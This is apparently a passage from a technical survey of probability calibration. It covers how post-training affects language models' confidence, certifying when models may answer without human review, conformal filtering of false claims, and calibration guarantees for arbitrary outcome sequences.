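Suppose the evidence available to a model supports one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. A calibrated model that samples answers in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the model towards always giving the first answer. Its confidence, measured by agreement between samples, rises to 100%, but its accuracy rises only to 60%.

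The best-known evidence is a pair of calibration curves for GPT-4 that OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated, and the model after reinforcement learning was less well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues compared two kinds of further training on the same base model, Mistral-7B. They found that a version trained on example responses with log loss stayed fairly well calibrated. A version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, was significantly miscalibrated.

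Some of the calibration a model loses in preference tuning can be recovered. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a binned calibration error of 0.195 for a Llama model after DPO. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.113, and further training with a calibration term in the loss reduced it to 0.024. Training on the calibration term alone brought the error close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

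A base model's calibration can also help correct the confidence of other models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model to adjust the confidence of a post-trained one without labels. With a small Gemma model as the reference, the binned error of GPT-4o fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. These results come from particular test sets, and without labels the method cannot detect whether the reference model is itself miscalibrated on a new task.

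Kalai and colleagues propose instead to change the reward, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, with t stated in the question. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.) This reward would teach a model when to abstain, but it doesn't by itself produce a calibrated probability.

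### Confidence that the model states

A user can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. This percentage is part of the generated text, so calibrated token probabilities don't ensure that it matches how often the model is right. If people in the training text are right only 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, a model that imitates them perfectly will also overstate its confidence.

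Recent models can be poorly calibrated. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tests models that label texts for researchers. When GPT-5-mini rated how much sense of control the emotion in a text conveys, the binned error of its stated confidence was 0.624. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.005, but temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.351 because it can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it.

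The recalibrated confidence was probably of little use, though, because it seems to have reflected that most labels were wrong but barely helped identify which ones. The results after temperature scaling are what a constant confidence of 50% would produce if about 15% of the labels were right. After Platt scaling, the Brier score was 0.130, close to the 0.127 that a constant forecast of 15% would get.

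Words such as "probably" are no more dependable. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared the hedging phrases of 13 models with how consistently each model repeated the same claim across samples. They estimated the average consistency behind each of GPT-5's phrases on one set of questions, and these estimates were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0.08 and 0.12, but the order of its phrases, ranked by consistency, was much less stable across datasets. A user therefore can't learn what a phrase means on one task and rely on that meaning on another. The study measured consistency rather than correctness, so it doesn't show how often claims marked "probably" are true.

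### Training for stated confidence

Developers can make a model's stated confidence part of its training reward. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) uses a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the model's stated confidence. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p². This is highest at p = q, where it equals q², so the model earns more by stating its true chance of being right and by answering more accurately.

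After this training, the binned calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Giving every answer 35.8% confidence would have produced a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, not just to lower its confidence.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a reasoning model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. The model attempts each problem several times, and training penalizes the squared difference between the first estimate and the share of attempts that succeed, and between the second estimate and the outcome of that attempt.

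The squared penalty has the same optimum whether the target for the first number is a single outcome or the group average, because single outcomes average out to the success rate. Finlay and colleagues argue that a single outcome is the wrong target, but using the group average mainly makes the target less noisy.

The reward also includes a point for each right answer. Without that point, a model could earn the full calibration reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

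With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method's binned error on mathematics problems was 52.5% lower than that of the best method that states confidence only once. Its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the best model's. On tasks outside its training, it had the lowest calibration error and Brier score of the methods compared on GPQA (difficult science questions) and TriviaQA, and was competitive but not the best on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier models.

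The loss argument gives a reason to expect calibration only on the training tasks, where a miscalibrated model could earn more reward by adjusting its stated confidence. Training never rewarded or penalized those adjustments on unfamiliar tasks. The results on GPQA and TriviaQA are encouraging, but they show how the method ranks against others and don't bound its error on a new task.

### What an outsider can check

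An outsider whose API access returns only text can't check the explanations for why a model should be calibrated. Estimating δ requires samples of the training text and the model's probabilities for whole answers, and the add-on test requires permission to train the model further, all of which the developer has.

The outsider can still check the resulting calibration, and stated confidence is the easiest kind to check because it takes only one response per question. Models also tend to state their confidence in round numbers, which makes a distribution-free bound possible. Suppose the outsider rounds each stated confidence to one of ten values and collects 500 labelled questions for each value. Then, by the inequality used in the credit case, there is at least a 90% probability that all ten observed accuracies are within 0.073 of the true ones.

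The bound holds only if the labelled questions are a random sample of those the outsider will ask later. Public benchmark questions are not such a sample, and the model may have seen their answers in training. The bound also covers only one version of the model with one form of prompt.

Checking confidence based on agreement between answers takes many more responses. With 50 samples per question, 1,000 questions require 50,000 responses, and the estimate of a true confidence of 0.7 still has a standard error of 0.065. An outside evaluator must also be able to sample from the model's unadjusted probabilities, because a setting that favours likely tokens makes the answers agree more often.

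Developers can publish calibration data that outsiders with access to only the final model can't collect, such as the GPT-4 curves from before and after reinforcement learning. But those curves cover multiple-choice questions, and neither of the 2025 theories gives a way to derive a bound from them for the questions that users ask.

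## Certifying when a language model may answer without review

A language model's stated confidence may be far too high and still help show which answers a person should check. An organization could let the model answer alone when its confidence reaches a threshold and send every other question to a person. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tests whether 200 labelled questions are enough to certify such a rule. A certificate here is a proved bound on the error rate among unreviewed answers, with a stated probability that the bound fails.

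The theorem in the cancer case gave no such bound, because it counted errors across all patients, including those on whom the model abstained.

### From a stated confidence to a decision

Shen used a laptop to run eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, whose weights anyone can download. The models had 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen applied the same procedure to each of the 22 pairs of model and question set.

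1. Ask the model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. Recalibrate the confidence with Platt scaling, using the 200 labelled questions.
3. For each possible threshold, count the answers that reach it and the errors among them.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold, and choose the lowest threshold whose bound is within the error budget.
5. Let the model answer new questions that reach the threshold, and send the rest to a person. If no threshold passes, the person gets every question.

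Step 2 doesn't change which questions the model can answer within the budget. Shen proves that any strictly increasing adjustment leaves the same groups of answers above the possible thresholds. The adjustment only makes the threshold easier to interpret. For the largest Qwen model on TruthfulQA, a stated confidence of 100% became 94%, and 90% became just under 70%, which is below the certified threshold of 70.2%.

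This result also allows steps 2 and 4 to use the same labels, because the raw confidences alone determine the groups. Isotonic regression uses the labels to decide which confidences to merge, so Shen doesn't certify thresholds based on it.

A well-calibrated model may still be too inaccurate to answer any question without review. On ARC, Platt scaling reduced the binned calibration error of Gemma3-1B from 0.687 to 0.030, but the model got only 25.5% of the questions right, about the rate expected from guessing. Temperature scaling, which can't bring these confidences below 0.5, left an error of 0.262. Shen proves that if all stated confidences are above 0.5 and accuracy is below 0.5, the remaining calibration error is more than 0.5 minus the accuracy. The paper reports that eight of the 22 pairs are within one percentage point of this lower bound, but its table shows three of them 1.5 to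 3 points above it.

### The binomial bound

Suppose 300 labelled answers reach a threshold and all are right. If the true error rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability is 5% when p is about 1.0%, so the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1.0%.

If the sample contains errors, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the error rate at which that many errors or fewer would have a 5% probability. Three errors in 300 answers give a bound of about 2.6%. The bound holds however good or bad the model's confidence scores are, provided that the labelled and future questions are independent draws from the same population. It limits only the average error rate above the threshold, so answers that barely reach the threshold may be wrong more often.

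### Correcting for the choice of threshold

These figures apply to a threshold that the analyst fixed before seeing the labels. Suppose the analyst tries ten thresholds, and all ten have true error rates slightly over the budget. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 50%. If the analyst reports only a threshold that passed, the bound can fail far more than 5% of the time.

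Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% among the thresholds, so with ten thresholds each test has a 0.5% chance of failure. For 300 answers without an error, setting (1 − p)³⁰⁰ to 0.005 gives a bound of about 1.75% instead of 1.0%. Shen makes this correction for every confidence level that appears in the calibration set, about 20 on average, which would raise the bound to 2.0%. Strictly, the correction needs a list of thresholds that doesn't depend on the data. Confidences are whole numbers from 0 to 100, so that list has 101 entries and the bound would be 2.5%.

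Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids this problem. The analyst starts with the highest threshold, tests each one at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The analyst can certify a threshold whose true error rate is over the budget only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. *Learn then Test* (2021) proves that this guarantee holds for any order chosen in advance. A threshold with 300 error-free answers gets the 1.0% bound, however many thresholds came before it.

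The drawback is that an early failure ends the search. At 95% confidence, certifying a 10% error budget requires at least 29 answers even if none is wrong, so a search that starts with a smaller group must fail. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) starts from the highest threshold on a grid that keeps at least 20 answers. But its simplest test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, needs 150 error-free answers to certify a 10% budget at 90% confidence, so the search ends immediately if the first threshold keeps fewer. *Learn then Test* also allows several starting points in the order and divides the failure probability among them.

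Another option is to choose the threshold on one set of labels and certify it on another, as in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026). This needs no correction for the number of thresholds tried, but it leaves fewer labels for computing the bound. In one of that paper's tests, the error rate was estimated from only 22 cases. Six failures gave an upper bound of 47% and eight gave 56%, so two more failures were enough to change whether a policy met a 50% error budget.

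Using the same labels to choose a prompt or a model creates the same problem. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) divides the failure probability by the number of candidate prompts. Shen gives each of the 22 pairs its own 5% failure probability, so a team that tries all eleven models on its questions and deploys one that passes should divide that 5% by eleven.

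### The share of questions the models may answer

With an error budget of 20%, three of the 22 pairs received a certificate. The table shows how they did on new questions from the same sets.

| Model and question set | Errors if the model answers everything | Share answered under the certificate | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
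| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a budget of 10%, no pair received one.

In the first two rows, the model was good enough that the threshold let it answer almost every question. In the third, the threshold sent 56% of the questions to a person and lowered the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%. These models' stated confidence is a weak guide to whether an answer is right. The probability that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one was at most 0.66 for any pair, where 0.5 is chance.

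Kotte shows how many questions any method must send to a person when the model's error rate is above the budget. The minimum share is

(error rate − budget) / (1 − budget),

which a method reaches only if every question it sends is one the model would get wrong. For the third row, this is (0.215 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 2%. The difference between 2% and 56% comes from the weak confidence signal and the allowance for a small sample. Kotte also tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on tasks such as extracting names from text. With error targets of 20% or less, the best of three bounds certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target.

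The small calibration set explains much of the failure at 10%. With 200 answers and 20 thresholds, the bound is within 10% only if at most 8 answers are wrong, but a model with an error rate of 8.2% gets about 16 wrong on average. A single threshold fixed in advance would allow 12 errors. If that threshold kept all 200 answers, the model's chance of passing would rise from about 1% to 16%. With 20 thresholds, the model would need about 2,200 labelled questions for an even chance of passing.

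A capable model can be refused a certificate because of an unlucky sample. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the ARC questions right, more than Qwen2.5-7B, but received no certificate at 20%. With 20 thresholds, the bound allows 24 errors in 200 answers, and a model with a true error rate of 10.8% exceeds that in about a quarter of calibration sets. Shen regards a refusal as useful because it shows that a model lacks a capability, but a narrow failure may only reflect the sample, so a team should label more questions before rejecting the model.

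All eleven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and stronger ones would probably pass more often.

### Removing claims from a long answer

Certified deferral accepts or rejects an answer as a whole. That suits multiple-choice questions, but a biography might contain twenty claims, of which two are false. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents conformal factuality, a method that removes doubtful claims until the rest of the answer is correct with a stated probability.

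1. Split each answer into separate claims. Mohri and Hashimoto use GPT-4 for this.
2. Score each claim. Their most promising score comes from generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many contain the claim.
3. For each of n calibration questions, label every claim as right or wrong, and find the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are right.
4. Sort these n thresholds and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, as for the conformal threshold in the cancer case.
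5. For a new question, delete every claim that scores below this threshold and merge the rest into an answer.

Suppose an answer has claims that score 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the one that scores 2 is false. The threshold for this question has to be above 2, which also removes the true claim that scored 1.

The proof applies the same rank argument to the lowest safe threshold for each question. Such a threshold always exists because an empty answer counts as correct. With 50 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the method uses the 46th smallest threshold, so the filtered answer contains no false claims with probability at least 46/51, or about 90%. This probability is an average over calibration sets, whereas Shen's certificate fails for at most 5% of them.

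Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, the filter removed around half of the claims and raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. For questions from Google searches, it removed a quarter of the claims and raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, it removed only a tenth of the claims and raised the share by a similar amount.

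Mathematics raises another difficulty because each step of a solution relies on earlier ones. If the filter deletes the second step, the third may be true but unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee to solutions whose remaining steps still follow from one another. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this requires knowing the true dependencies between steps, which may not be available in practice.

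### How much of the answer remains

The main complaint about conformal factuality is that it can remove most of the answer. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) show that, with a 90% target, the filter removed nearly all of GPT-3.5's answer to a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Across a set of medical questions, the filter kept 24% of the claims on average, and a learned combination of four scores raised this to 39%.

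Their other method keeps at least 70% of the claims in most answers and adjusts the stated probability instead. For the vaccine question, it kept almost the whole answer and lowered the stated probability that all of it was right to 63%. The analyst chooses ranges of probability and groups of questions in advance. The theorem ensures that, within each range and group, the average stated probability equals the probability that an answer has no false claim. This is a form of calibration within groups, averaged over calibration sets. The method's advantage is that the user gets a readable answer with a warning of how likely it is to contain an error.

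A single threshold can also be too strict for one topic and too lenient for another. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) found this for a Mistral model's answers about inventions and landmarks, respectively. Varying the threshold with the prompt brought both topics closer to the target, but the theorem still guarantees the target only on average over topics.

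Rehman and Yeh (2026) found larger losses in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which tested two models on three question sets. The models searched for documents in several rounds before answering. With a 95% target, filtering raised the share of answers with no unsupported claim from 55.6%–76.0% to 95.8%–97.2%. But only 4% to 31% of the claims remained, and only 10% to 51% of the filtered answers contained any claims.

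Some of this loss occurs because each calibration set had only 30 questions. With a 95% target, step 4 selects the largest of the 30 thresholds, so one bad answer determines the threshold for all the others. A larger calibration set would make the threshold less extreme, but it wouldn't improve how well the scores separate true claims from false ones.

Empty answers also inflate the success rate. For GPT-4o-mini on the Google search questions, 96.4% of all filtered answers met the standard, but only 71.7% of the non-empty ones did. As with the single answers in the cancer case, the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the non-empty answers taken separately.

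### Assumptions about questions, graders and model versions

Both methods assume that users' questions resemble those in the calibration set. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Kotte found that the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets.

Without any labels, an operator can check whether new questions resemble the old ones in topic and in the model's confidence, but this may miss the problem. With the threshold set on ARC, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 99.8% of the TruthfulQA questions, and 30.8% of its answers were wrong. An operator could not have detected these errors from the share of questions answered. Grading a random sample of the answers that real users receive is a better check, because the binomial bound then applies directly to their questions.

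The format of a benchmark can also invalidate a certificate. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started with, the right answer came first in all 817 questions. A program that always chose the first option would have answered all 200 calibration questions correctly, giving an error bound of 1.5% at a single threshold. That bound would be valid only for questions that list the right answer first. After Shen shuffled the options, always choosing the first was right 24.8% of the time.

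The next assumption is that the grader is right. Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but long answers need a grader to judge each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto judged the claims themselves after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. Rehman and Yeh used the same model to write the answers, split them into claims and judge the claims, so their percentages measure what that model accepts as supported. If a grader accepts a third of wrong answers as right, a certified limit of 5% on the errors it finds allows a true error rate of up to 7.5%.

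People can check a grader by regrading a random sample of its verdicts. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) guarantees that a model's verdicts will agree with human ones by choosing when to trust each of several judge models. A certificate based on such verdicts must allow for the remaining disagreements and any mistakes in the human labels.

Finally, the model version, the prompt and the sampling settings have to stay the same. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a small Qwen model. The share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones to simulate a model making more mistakes, and the share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought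 the share back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

The evidence on prompts is more limited. Shen reworded the prompt for three models, and their accuracy changed by at most four percentage points. The calibration error was also low after recalibration with the new prompt, but this doesn't show that a threshold certified with the old prompt is still valid.

Operators can record their own prompts and settings, and those who run a downloaded model can verify that its files haven't changed. Users of a hosted model depend on the provider to keep a fixed version available, such as the dated snapshot of GPT-4o-mini that Rehman and Yeh used. They can look for changes by asking the calibration questions again with random sampling turned off. A changed model needs a new certificate. The old answer key can supply the labels for multiple-choice questions, but someone has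 to grade the new claims in long answers.

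## Guarantees that hold for any sequence of outcomes

The guarantees described so far hold only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can have a guarantee without that assumption. It holds even if a recession or a move to a new hospital changes the cases, or an opponent picks outcomes to make the forecasts look bad. But it applies only to the average record over a long series of forecasts.

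### A forecaster who is certain of being calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a weather forecaster who assigns a probability to every possible sequence of weather and updates these probabilities each day by the rules of probability. He proves that such a forecaster, whom he calls coherent, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run.

If outcomes follow the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error (outcome minus forecast) is zero each day, whatever happened before, so the errors tend to cancel. Over 10,000 days, the average error has a standard deviation of at most 0.005. The same bound holds for any 10,000 days picked by a rule that doesn't use the day's own outcome, such as days with a forecast near 30% or days that follow rain.

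The theorem describes the forecaster's beliefs, not the weather. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. That person is coherent but will soon be wrong. Dawid saw the theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence, because a coherent forecaster can't treat a bad record as evidence of miscalibration. He doubted that a coherent forecaster could be calibrated for every sequence of weather, but did not rule it out.

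### An opponent who reacts to the forecast

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated for every sequence of outcomes. Suppose that after a forecast of x, the chance of rain is x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. No forecast then equals the chance of rain that results from it. For example, it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.8.

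A simpler opponent makes it rain exactly when the forecast is 0.5 or less. Every forecast then misses the outcome by at least 0.5, so the calibration error is at least 0.5. This strategy works against any method that computes a single forecast from past data, including every recalibration method described so far. Anyone who knew the forecaster's method could work out each outcome in advance, so the outcomes aren't inherently unpredictable.

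The weather doesn't react to forecasts, but spammers and fraudsters do change their behaviour in response to a model's scores.

### Randomising between neighbouring forecasts

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can bring the calibration error as close to zero as desired for every sequence of outcomes, given enough days. The opponent may know the probabilities of each possible forecast but has to fix the outcome without seeing the draw.

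Foster later published a shorter argument, *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999). Its method can use the forecasts 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, which are the midpoints of bins of width 0.1.

1. For each forecast, compute how often it rained on the days that received it.
2. If a forecast's rate lies within its own bin, or the forecast is still unused, give that forecast.
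3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts such that the lower one's rate is above its bin and the higher one's rate is below its bin. Choose between them at random, giving the one with the larger error less often.

Such a pair always exists when step 2 fails. The lowest bin's rate can only be too high, because that bin starts at 0, and the highest bin's rate can only be too low, because that bin ends at 1, so the rates must switch from too high to too low somewhere between them.

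Suppose the forecaster has given forecasts of 0.35 and 0.45 on 100 days each, and it rained on 43 of the 0.35 days and 39 of the 0.45 days. The two bins meet at 0.4, which corresponds to 40 rainy days in 100, so the first forecast has 3 rainy days too many and the second has 1 too few. The method then forecasts 0.35 with probability 1/4 and 0.45 with probability 3/4.

If it rains, either the excess of 3 grows to 3.6 or the shortfall of 1 shrinks to 0.4. With these odds, the sum of the two squared errors rises on average by 0.36 if it rains and by 0.16 if it stays dry. With errors counted in days, as here, the average rise is never more than 1 per day, whatever the opponent does.

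After T days, the squared errors therefore add up to at most T on average. With m possible forecasts, the errors themselves add up to at most √(mT). A rate inside its bin can still differ from the midpoint by half the bin's width, which adds at most T/(2m). Dividing by T gives an average calibration error of at most

√(m/T) + 1/(2m).

With 100 forecasts and a million days, this is 0.015. The average is over the forecaster's random draws, which are the only source of randomness in the argument.

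The opponent must not see the draw, so the guarantee fails if a published forecast can influence the event. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, and Finite Recall* (Foster and Hart, 2015) avoids this problem by combining nearby forecasts when measuring calibration. A forecaster can guarantee this smoother form of calibration without randomising, even if the opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

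### How fast the error can shrink

The best choice of m is about T^(1/3), which makes the total error grow like T^(2/3). The average error shrinks like T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many days. This was the best known rate for more than two decades, until *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) lowered the total error's exponent below 2/3 by an unspecified small constant. The paper also proves that no method can bring that exponent below 0.54389, so halving the average error must take at least about 4.6 times as many days, compared with four times for independent samples.

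The method sometimes offsets an earlier error with a wrong forecast. If it has rained on fewer than 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.3, and today's chance of rain is 0.6, another forecast of 0.3 lowers the calibration error but misleads anyone planning for today.

The proof starts with a forecaster who knows each day's chance of rain. A general theorem about games then shows that an equally good method exists without this knowledge, but it doesn't provide a practical algorithm. In *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, Zhang (2026) constructs an algorithm whose running time for T forecasts grows like T^(7/2) × log T. For 10,000 forecasts, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ steps, so the older method remains the practical choice.

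### Adaptive conformal inference

Prediction sets can have a guarantee for every sequence without randomising. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) start from ordinary conformal prediction, which the cancer case used to set a threshold for a target error rate α. They replace α with a working level α_t and change it after each outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

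Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, other things equal. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

The proof first shows that the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the level falls below 0, the method outputs every possible outcome, so the next prediction is a hit and the level rises. If it exceeds 1, the method outputs the empty set, so the next prediction is a miss and the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level can't go below 0 or above 1 by more than γ.

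Adding up the first T updates gives

α_{T+1} − α₁ = γT × (α − average error).

The left-hand side is at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ in size, so

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α₁ = α = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.905/50, or about 0.018. The average error can therefore fall below 10% by up to 1.8 percentage points, but it can exceed 10% by at most 0.105/50, or about 0.2 points, because the level starts only 0.1 above zero.

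The bound holds with certainty, however bad the model is. Oakes's opponent can't break it, because the method can output a set that contains every outcome, and such a set can't miss. The method also has to get only one average right, whereas a calibrated forecaster has to match the observed rate at every forecast value. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than that of methods for exchangeable or nearly exchangeable data, because it applies only to the average over the whole stream.

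### Predicting stock volatility through 2008

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock prices, predicting the square of each day's return. They used GARCH, a standard volatility model, refitted each day to the previous 1,250 trading days, and aimed for 90% coverage with γ = 0.005. A second version kept the working level fixed at 0.1. They measured both versions' coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days, about two years.

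The fixed version's coverage strayed far from 90% at times. The fixed version failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage stayed within the range expected if each prediction independently had a 10% chance of missing. Of the 12 stocks examined, the paper features the four on which the fixed version clearly failed, but the adaptive version did well on all 12.

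The result also depended on how the researchers measured the model's errors. They first divided each error by the predicted volatility, which kept typical errors similar in calm and turbulent markets. Without this division, the adaptive version's coverage varied much more, although the long-run theorem applies with or without it.

### Long runs of errors

An average over time can hide long failures. Dagan and colleagues give the example of a place where it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated over the whole period but off by 50 percentage points throughout each half.

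Adaptive conformal inference responds sooner, but with γ = 0.005 and a level of 0.1, an opponent can still cause 23 misses in a row before the sets contain every outcome. The sum used in the proof also bounds the error rate over shorter periods. Over any L consecutive predictions, the level changes by at most 1 + 2γ, so the error rate is within (1 + 2γ)/(γL) of the target. Over 500 trading days, the bound is 0.40, which allows an error rate of 50% when the target is 10%.

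Raising γ to 0.05 reduces this bound to 0.044 but makes the sets less stable. Three misses in a row would then lower the level from 0.1 to below zero, and the next set would contain every possible outcome.

Gibbs and Candès prove a closer guarantee for environments that change slowly. It assumes that the environment moves at random between states, with the next state depending only on the current one, and that the method has run long enough to settle down. In each state, some working level would give exactly the target error rate. Let δ be the average change in that ideal level from one prediction to the next. If the conformal thresholds are otherwise accurate, the mean squared gap between the actual chance of a miss and α is at most

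(1 + γ)δ/γ + γ/2.

With γ = 0.005, the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.05 if there is no change and at most 0.15 if δ = 0.0001. Even slow change therefore makes the bound loose for a target of 0.1, and analysts rarely know δ.

### Calibrated but useless forecasts

A method can meet these guarantees without learning anything about the individual cases. For example, in every ten cases it could output the set of all possible outcomes nine times and the empty set once, for an error rate of exactly 10%. Adaptive conformal inference behaves much like this when γ is very large, which is also when its long-run bound is tightest.

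Calibrated probabilities can be just as uninformative. In *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, Gupta and Ramdas (2023) ran Foster's randomised method on rain records from Pittsburgh for 2008 to 2012. After about 2,000 forecasts, it gave a 0.35 chance of rain every time, close to the overall rate of about 0.37. It had no access to features such as air pressure, so it had little information besides past rain.

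Gupta and Ramdas therefore start from a trained model and keep adjusting its scores. Their online Platt scaling uses the same logistic curve as in the credit case but updates its two constants after every outcome. In one simulation of 6,000 cases, they trained a model on the first 1,000 and let the features drift. By the end, the model's predictions were the reverse of the truth, and online Platt scaling was flipping them.

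For any sequence of outcomes, online Platt scaling has a total log loss close to that of the best single logistic curve chosen after all the outcomes are known. If the squares of the curve's two constants sum to at most 4, and the model's scores lie between 0.01 and 0.99, the average log loss of online Platt scaling over 10,000 forecasts exceeds the curve's by at most about 0.05. But the best logistic curve may itself be miscalibrated, so Gupta and Ramdas add a step called calibeating.

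### Calibeating

Foster and Hart (2023) coined the term "calibeating" for improving on another forecaster by at least that forecaster's calibration error. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) defines this as achieving a Brier score lower than the other forecaster's by at least the calibration part of that forecaster's score, apart from a small error.

The simplest version bins the old forecasts much as in the credit case, but fixes the bins in advance and updates each bin's rate after every outcome. It still groups cases by the model's forecasts, so the new forecasts keep most of the model's ability to tell cases apart.

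This version has no calibration guarantee, because its forecasts are deterministic and Oakes's opponent can defeat them. A second version runs Foster's randomised method separately in each bin. With bins of width ε, its average calibration error for any sequence is at most

ε/2 + 2/(ε√T).

With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.25 after 10,000 forecasts and 0.07 after a million. It is weaker than the bound for the method without a model because the forecaster has to keep ten separate records calibrated.

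Gupta and Ramdas also bound the loss of sharpness, which they measure by averaging the squared outcome rates of the bins. If the event happens half the time, this measure is 0.25 for a forecaster who always gives the same forecast and 0.5 for one who is always right. The randomised version with ε = 0.1 is guaranteed to lose at most about 0.20 after 10,000 forecasts and 0.10 after a million. Even a loss of 0.10 would be 40% of the difference between those two forecasters.

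Gupta and Ramdas measured much smaller losses of sharpness, usually about 0.005 or less, on four public datasets, including credit default and bank marketing. They created drift by sorting the cases by a feature such as age. The simple version had the lowest calibration error on all four datasets, with and without drift, beating the randomised version that has the guarantee. A user who faces no opponent may reasonably prefer the simple version, but would be relying on experiments rather than a proof of calibration.

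### Outcomes that arrive late or never

All these methods need the outcome of one forecast before making the next. Rain forecasters usually have it within a day, but lenders may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes and outcomes that arrive in large batches as open problems for their method.

When outcomes arrive late, the simplest response is to make each update when its outcome arrives, and the earlier proof extends to this case. Suppose every outcome arrives d predictions late. When the level falls below zero, new sets contain every possible outcome, but up to d earlier misses may not have been counted yet, and these can push the level lower. The level therefore stays between −(d + 1)γ and 1 + (d + 1)γ, which adds at most d/T to the bound on the average error.

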